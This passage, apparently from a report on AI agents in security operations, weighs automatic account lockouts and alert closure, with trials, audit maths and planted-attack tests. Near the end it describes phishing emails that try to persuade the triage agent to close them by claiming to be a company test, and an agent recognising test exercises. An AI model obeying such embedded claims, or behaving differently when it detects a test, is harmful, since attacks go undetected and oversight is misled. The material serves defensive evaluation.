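Microsoft said the logging error affected "a small percentage of users" but did not say how many organisations were affected. Cyber Security News reported that Microsoft found no evidence of unauthorised access, so the lockouts that followed these alerts were probably false containments. Restoring one user's access is usually simple, but restoring access for a company on a holiday weekend is harder if the locked-out users include the administrators who would do it.

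### Caps, emergency accounts and approval

If Defender had been limited to disabling five accounts an hour in Enriquez's test, it would have taken three hours to disable all 18, which might have given someone time to intervene. But this limit doesn't control which accounts are disabled first. If the order were random, the administrator's account would be among the first five 28% of the time, and an attacker might be able to influence the order. The SOC therefore needs a separate rule for administrators, such as always leaving at least two accounts that can undo the agent's actions. Agent-Lock has a similar check for whether an action would cut off sign-in services.

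Microsoft's pages on configuring attack disruption and excluding accounts from it don't mention a limit that customers can set on how many accounts it disables. A SOC could adapt Microsoft's sample query for finding disabled accounts to page someone when the count passes five in an hour. This would warn staff but wouldn't stop Defender from disabling more accounts.

A cap on the Entra lockouts would have worked best at Microsoft. A firm with two affected users wouldn't have reached a limit of five, and its own data wouldn't have looked like a mass lockout. Microsoft could see alerts across all its customers and could have paused them when the number jumped. It also knew that it had just invalidated the tokens itself, which would have been the most useful fact for anyone deciding whether to believe the alerts.

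Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, analyse a similar failure in a hypothetical company. After maintenance, the clocks on some systems drift apart and users' one-time codes stop working. An agent mistakes the failed sign-ins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. They criticise the lack of any limit on the blast radius and note that the agent had no signal that maintenance was under way. They propose that the agent stop, or only make recommendations, whenever it detects such a signal. The Entra lockouts suggest that the scenario is realistic.

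An emergency account would have helped in both real cases, though only after the lockouts had begun. Microsoft advises organisations to keep at least two. To keep the account usable during a mass lockout, the team has to exempt it from every system that can block it, which may include attack disruption, custom detections, conditional access policies and the agent's own tools. A company with a hybrid network also needs emergency access to both Active Directory and the cloud.

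When someone uses the account, the alert also has to reach a person who can receive it without signing in to a disabled account.

Requiring human approval before disabling an administrator would probably have preserved access to Enriquez's domain if the approver had refused or been slow to answer. It would have helped less with the Entra lockouts, because an approver would have seen an alert from Microsoft about leaked credentials and had little reason to doubt it. Petri mentions that some of the affected users had credentials that shouldn't have been vulnerable to ordinary password leaks, but an approver would have needed to know that about each user to doubt the alert.

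Kang and colleagues go further and want both the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for identity systems to approve any high-impact action on accounts. This makes a careless approval less likely but takes longer. If each person independently has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, there is only a 64% chance that both will.

While it waits, the agent could take one of the milder steps the researchers suggest, such as asking the user for another proof of identity or blocking sign-ins from one source. Either would hinder an intruder without removing the administrator's account.

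A SOC can rehearse recovery in a test domain by disabling every ordinary administrator and timing how long the on-call analyst takes to restore them with the emergency account. If that takes four hours at two in the morning, the team should assume a four-hour recovery when it estimates the damage from a wrong containment.

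## Closing alerts without an analyst

If an agent closes an alert about a real attack, nobody complains, as an administrator would after being locked out, so the team is less likely to notice the mistake quickly.

Closing an alert looks like one of the safest things an agent can do, because it doesn't change any laptop, account or server. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, needs little more than permission to read security data and manage alerts. It makes the final decision only on alerts it judges to be false alarms, which it labels as false positives and resolves. If it judges an alert to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

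Closing an alert counts as a write under Zeltser's test because the agent could reopen it. But in practice, a wrongly closed alert is hard to reopen in time because nothing prompts anyone to look at the case again.

Software already closed alerts before AI agents were introduced. Defender has tuning rules that resolve alerts matching set conditions, including a built-in rule for emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft's agent skips alerts that a rule has already resolved, so its setup turns off the built-in rules for the alert types it handles. The SOC then has to test the agent to learn which alerts it will close, whereas it could find this out for the built-in rules by reading them.

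### When a review is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the share of closed alerts that are real attacks, $R$ the cost of having an analyst review one alert, $c$ the share of attacks the analyst would catch, and $M$ the damage prevented by catching one. Closing without review is better when

$$q < \frac{R}{cM}$$

The median full investigation takes 45 minutes, according to Kohgadai. At £40 an hour for an analyst, that costs £30. If the analyst would catch 80% of attacks and each catch would prevent £100,000 of damage, the SOC should close alerts without review only when fewer than about one in 2,700 is an attack. If a five-minute check caught just as many attacks, the limit would be about one in 24,000.

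These costs are invented, but any realistic ones would also give a very small limit. It is therefore harder for a track record to justify letting an agent close alerts than letting it isolate workstations, where it could be wrong fairly often and still be worth using.

The formula assumes that an analyst would otherwise look at the alert. Microsoft says teams leave 42% of alerts uninvestigated. For those alerts $c$ is zero, and an agent that examines them all and catches a few attacks is an improvement, even if it wrongly closes alerts about other attacks. The same agent could make a SOC less safe if it took over alerts that analysts now check properly. A team should find out which alerts its analysts skip before deciding what the agent may close.

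### What analysts ask language models for

Analysts with access to a language model have seldom asked it for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a managed security provider, sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, mostly what a command found on a machine would do, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a judgement such as "is it malicious?" Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for such a judgement, and those came from seven people.

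CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context to a direct answer. That may be true, but they also had little reason to ask for a direct answer. The model had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. Its verdict would have been of little use because it was based on a command, without details of the alert, the user or the machine.

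Some analysts may also have received verdicts without asking, because GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour when it explained a command. Singh and colleagues didn't systematically code its answers. They also didn't measure whether the answers were right or improved anyone's decisions, a gap that *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also notes. The participants were volunteers, and one sent about 600 of the queries. The study is good evidence of how analysts at one firm used a general chatbot, but it can't show how they would treat an agent that has already read the logs and closed the case.

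An agent that closes alerts also writes the record of why it closed them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a closed alert could miss the same detail the agent missed.

### A randomised trial with planted errors

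The best evidence on automatic closure comes from a trial of an earlier version of the Microsoft phishing agent described above. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 outside security analysts to classify 25 emails each as malicious or not. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

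The control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, without the agent's help. Another 56 saw the emails the agent considered malicious first, with its verdict and explanation for each email. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly. Because only 11 were malicious, this rules out miss rates above about 24% but not lower ones. To see how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, marking one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious. These errors lowered both the agent's precision and the share of malicious emails it caught to 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples.

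Of the 56 analysts who saw a planted "not malicious" verdict on one malicious email, about 26 (46%) missed that email, compared with about nine of 52 (17%) in the control group. The wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, as about half of the analysts misjudged those emails with or without the agent.

The analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. They earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so calling an email malicious gave a higher expected score only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. After a "not malicious" verdict, that chance was 5% unless the analyst found further evidence. The order of the queue may also have contributed, because these emails came late for the analysts who saw verdicts. The published comparison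 leaves out the group that had the same order without verdicts, which could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails that the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close them. The agent didn't close any emails during the trial, but Bono calculated from the analysts' answers that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time under that arrangement. They would find about three times as many if 20% of the emails were malicious and the agent was only 80% accurate.

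About 83% of the gain came from taking the cleared emails out of the queue, and only 17% from the verdicts and explanations. An agent that only advised analysts would therefore save far less than one with the authority to clear emails itself. Analysts didn't work much faster with the agent's verdicts. The paper's times are labelled as seconds but make sense only as minutes, and they imply about 51 minutes for a queue of 25 with the verdicts and 57 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Microsoft nevertheless advertises "up to 550% faster malicious email detection" without mentioning that most of the gain comes from emails no analyst reads.

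Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails, whereas automatic closure would catch none, so the 46% they missed doesn't show that review adds little. The table applies the trial's rates to 1,000 reported emails, 119 of them malicious, the same proportion as in Microsoft's live sample. An agent with 80% precision that catches 80% of malicious emails would clear 881 of the 1,000, including 24 malicious ones.

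| Who reviews the 881 cleared emails | Analyst time | Malicious emails caught, out of 24 | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 26 hours | 13 | 120 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 35 hours | 20 | 300 |

When reviewers can see the verdict, they spend about two hours, or £80 at the earlier wage, for each malicious email they catch. Many firms would pay that to prevent a stolen password. Hiding the verdict helps reviewers catch more malicious emails at about the same cost per email, but it also produces 300 false alarms that somebody has to sort out. A SOC could reasonably decide against both kinds of review, but it would then miss about 24 phishing emails in every 1,000 reports.

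Bono also reports that automatic closure did not weaken protection. With the less accurate agent, 70% of malicious emails were caught, compared with 79% when analysts worked alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial in which each analyst saw only five malicious emails could easily fail to detect a real drop of that size.

### Escalated alerts, and what "automate" covers

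The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested a different product, Dropzone AI, on two simulated alerts, one involving access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed sign-ins. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) press release, researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the tool in July and August 2025. The alliance says in the release that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on the content. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent.

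| Result | Storage alert | Sign-in alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion with Dropzone | 97% | 85% |
| Correct conclusion without it | 68% | 63% |
| Time saved with Dropzone | 45% | 61% |

These accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without the tool, which would reduce the improvement from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The alliance's figures are more likely to be right because they match its headline claim of a 22% to 29% improvement.

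The study supports using AI to assist analysts, but it did not test closing alerts without them. Both alerts had already reached the stage where a person needed to investigate, and a person made every decision. Two alerts are also too few to estimate how often a tool would wrongly close a rare attack among thousands of harmless events. Even with Dropzone's help, 15% of participants reached the wrong conclusion about the failed sign-ins.

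In *The agentic SOC*, Microsoft gives a much-quoted figure for live work: its agents "automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations" under the expert supervision of its own defenders. Microsoft doesn't define "automate", which could mean at least three things: the agents gather evidence and leave the verdict to a person, they reach a verdict that a person confirms, or they close the case and people check some of the closures later. Microsoft also doesn't give the number of cases or the error rate.

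The 75% figure would be least impressive if it counted only closures. Microsoft says elsewhere that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations. If that holds for these investigations, an agent could close 75% of them without ever recognising an attack. To judge the figure, readers also need to know the share of real attacks that the agents closed by mistake. In the post that reports the 75%, Microsoft also says that SOCs shouldn't measure progress by how much work they automate, and that advice applies to this figure too.

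### Running an agent silently

Before letting an agent close alerts, a team can run it in a shadow trial alongside analysts who can't see its verdicts. Bono's result shows that analysts who see a verdict tend to agree with it, so a trial that showed them the agent's verdicts would partly compare those verdicts with themselves.

The team then compares the verdicts for each alert type. Senior analysts re-examine the disagreements without knowing which verdict was the agent's. If the results are good for one alert type, the team lets the agent close alerts of that type only and checks a sample of them afterwards. Microsoft's agent suits this approach because customers can switch individual alert types on and off. The performance page Microsoft describes shows daily activity, average triage time and computing costs, so the team may have to measure accuracy itself.

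An agent's rate of agreement with analysts is a poor measure of its performance when attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 20 real attacks and the analysts judge every alert correctly. An agent that closes every alert agrees with the analysts 99.8% of the time but misses every attack. An agent that flags 17 of the attacks and 300 harmless alerts, and closes the rest, agrees with them only about 97% of the time.

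| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with analysts | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Attacks closed by mistake | 20 | 3 |
| Harmless alerts left for analysts | 0 | 300 |

Agent A is useless but has the higher agreement rate, so the team should look at the share of real attacks that each agent closed, which is 100% for A and 15% for B. B's figure is a rough estimate, because three misses in 20 attacks are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

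Splitting the results by alert type makes the shortage of attacks worse, though it is otherwise sensible. Kohgadai's survey found a median of 100 alerts a day, and at that rate 10,000 alerts take more than three months to arrive. If those alerts fall into 50 types and include 20 attacks, at least 30 types will contain no attacks. The agent could agree with analysts on every alert of those types, and the team still wouldn't know whether it can recognise an attack.

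Analysts also make mistakes. If an analyst and the agent both miss an attack, that counts as agreement, so reviewing disagreements can't uncover the attack. Such shared misses are more likely if a vendor trains the agent on analysts' decisions, as Blackpoint does.

Good trial results can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Analysts can teach Microsoft's agent by correcting its verdicts on emails, and it stores approved corrections as lessons for similar cases. If an analyst teaches it that messages from the payroll provider are legitimate, and an intruder later takes over an account at that provider, the lesson could lead the agent to close every report of phishing emails sent from that account. The team should therefore test a new lesson on old cases, as it would a new version of the agent.

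The grant can also require specific evidence for each closure. tianpan.co's *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (2026), a personal blog post, warns against closing every alert above a single confidence score, arguing that language models are good at listing possible explanations but mediocre at choosing between them. For the accountant's foreign sign-in, the explanations might be a holiday, the firm's remote-access service or a stolen password. Software outside the model could allow the closure only if her calendar shows the trip and the sign-in came from a device she had used before, and otherwise send the alert to an analyst. The agent would close fewer alerts, but it couldn't close one on the model's confidence alone.

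### Three attacks among 10,000 closed alerts

Once an agent is closing alerts, the usual safeguard is to have an analyst check a random sample. Suppose the agent has closed 10,000 alerts and three were real attacks. An analyst reviews 200, or 2%. Each attack has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

About 94% of the time, the audit will turn up nothing. If each review takes five minutes, a larger sample soon adds hours of work.

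| Closed alerts reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of three attacks | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 27% | 83 hours |
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 417 hours |
| 6,300 | 95% | 525 hours |

If the agent keeps missing attacks at the same rate and the team keeps reviewing 200 of every 10,000 closures, the team will need 17 audits on average to find the first missed attack. At 100 closures a day, that takes more than four and a half years. At 1,000 a day, it takes less than six months, but the analyst has 17 hours of reviews every ten days.

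A clean audit is therefore weak reassurance. If all 200 audited closures are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 150 missed attacks in 10,000 closures. In the earlier example, closing alerts without a full investigation was worthwhile only if fewer than one in 2,700, or about 0.04%, were attacks. To show that the agent was within that limit, the audit would have to check roughly 40 times as many closures and find no errors.

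These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the attack. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of wrong closures. At that rate, the chance of finding one falls from 6% to about 3%. Hiding the verdict and explanation until the reviewer has decided adds no work and, at the control group's miss rate, brings the chance back up to about 5%.

Random sampling works much better where attacks are common. In the phishing example, 24 of 881 cleared emails were malicious, about 2.7%. A random sample of 200 cleared emails would include five or six malicious ones on average, so a team could tell fairly quickly whether the agent was getting worse. This makes reported phishing a good first class of alerts to close automatically, even though the agent's error rate may be far higher there than elsewhere.

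### Riskier alerts and planted attacks

A team can find more missed attacks with the same 200 reviews by checking the closures most likely to be wrong or harmful. These might involve administrators' accounts, important servers, missing logs or an alert type the agent has only recently started handling. Suppose the team puts 1,000 of the 10,000 closed alerts into a high-risk group. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the three attacks if the group contains two of them, and if it contains none.

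| How the team spends 200 reviews | Two attacks in the high-risk group | None in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 6% | 6% |
| 150 on the high-risk group, 50 on the rest | 28% | 2% |
| All on the high-risk group | 36% | 0% |

Dividing the reviews between the high-risk group and the other alerts is usually better, because a team that never looks outside the high-risk group can't discover that it chose that group badly. The agent's confidence is a poor basis for choosing the group, because an attack that the agent closed with high confidence would be among the alerts that the team seldom checks. In Canale's simulation, the fine-tuned models' reported confidence was 90% for every answer.

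Weighted sampling also complicates the estimate of how many attacks the agent has missed. An attack found among the 150 high-risk reviews represents about seven alerts, because the team checked 15% of that group, while one found among the other 50 represents 180. If the team divided the attacks it found by 200, it would usually overstate the error rate, because high-risk alerts are overrepresented in the sample.

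Because real attacks are scarce, the team plants harmless versions of known attacks, lets them trigger the normal alerts, and counts how many the agent closes. If the agent closes 15% of attacks, as agent B does, 20 planted attacks would expose at least one mistake 96% of the time. With 20 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, the agent would also miss three, but a random sample of 200 closures would include at least one of them only 6% of the time. Even if the agent catches all 20 planted attacks, the test rules out only miss rates above 14%.

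However, a team can plant only the attacks it thinks of, so an agent that handles those well may still close an alert about an unfamiliar attack. The tests also have to look real, because an agent that can read the exercise schedule might correctly close an alert as a test, and the team would wrongly count it as a missed attack. Random samples are still useful for finding kinds of mistakes that nobody expected.

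Some planted attacks should try to persuade the agent to close the alert. An intruder gains far more from a closed alert than from an isolated laptop, and the sender of a phishing email controls nearly everything the agent reads in it. Bono reproduces an explanation in which Microsoft's agent reported no evidence of a "simulated scenario", presumably meaning a training exercise. An attacker might therefore write that the email is part of the company's phishing test. The team can include that claim in some of its planted emails and check whether it leads the agent to close the alert.

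A team can also test its auditors with planted attacks, just as it can test approvers with planted bad requests. If it puts ten attacks, marked as closed, into the review sample and the auditors catch only six, they may also miss real attacks, so an audit that finds none is weaker evidence that there were none.

A SOC can also make wrong closures easier to undo. If an agent had wrongly closed the alert about the accountant's sign-in, the later alert from her laptop could trigger a rule that reopens every alert about her from the past month and shows them to the analyst together. Microsoft offers a separate agent that hunts for undetected activity after a critical incident. Both approaches need the original evidence. The median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 14 days, so the SOC should keep the logs behind closed alerts for much longer than that. Both approaches also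 start only after a second alert or a known incident, so the planted attacks should include some that trigger only one alert.
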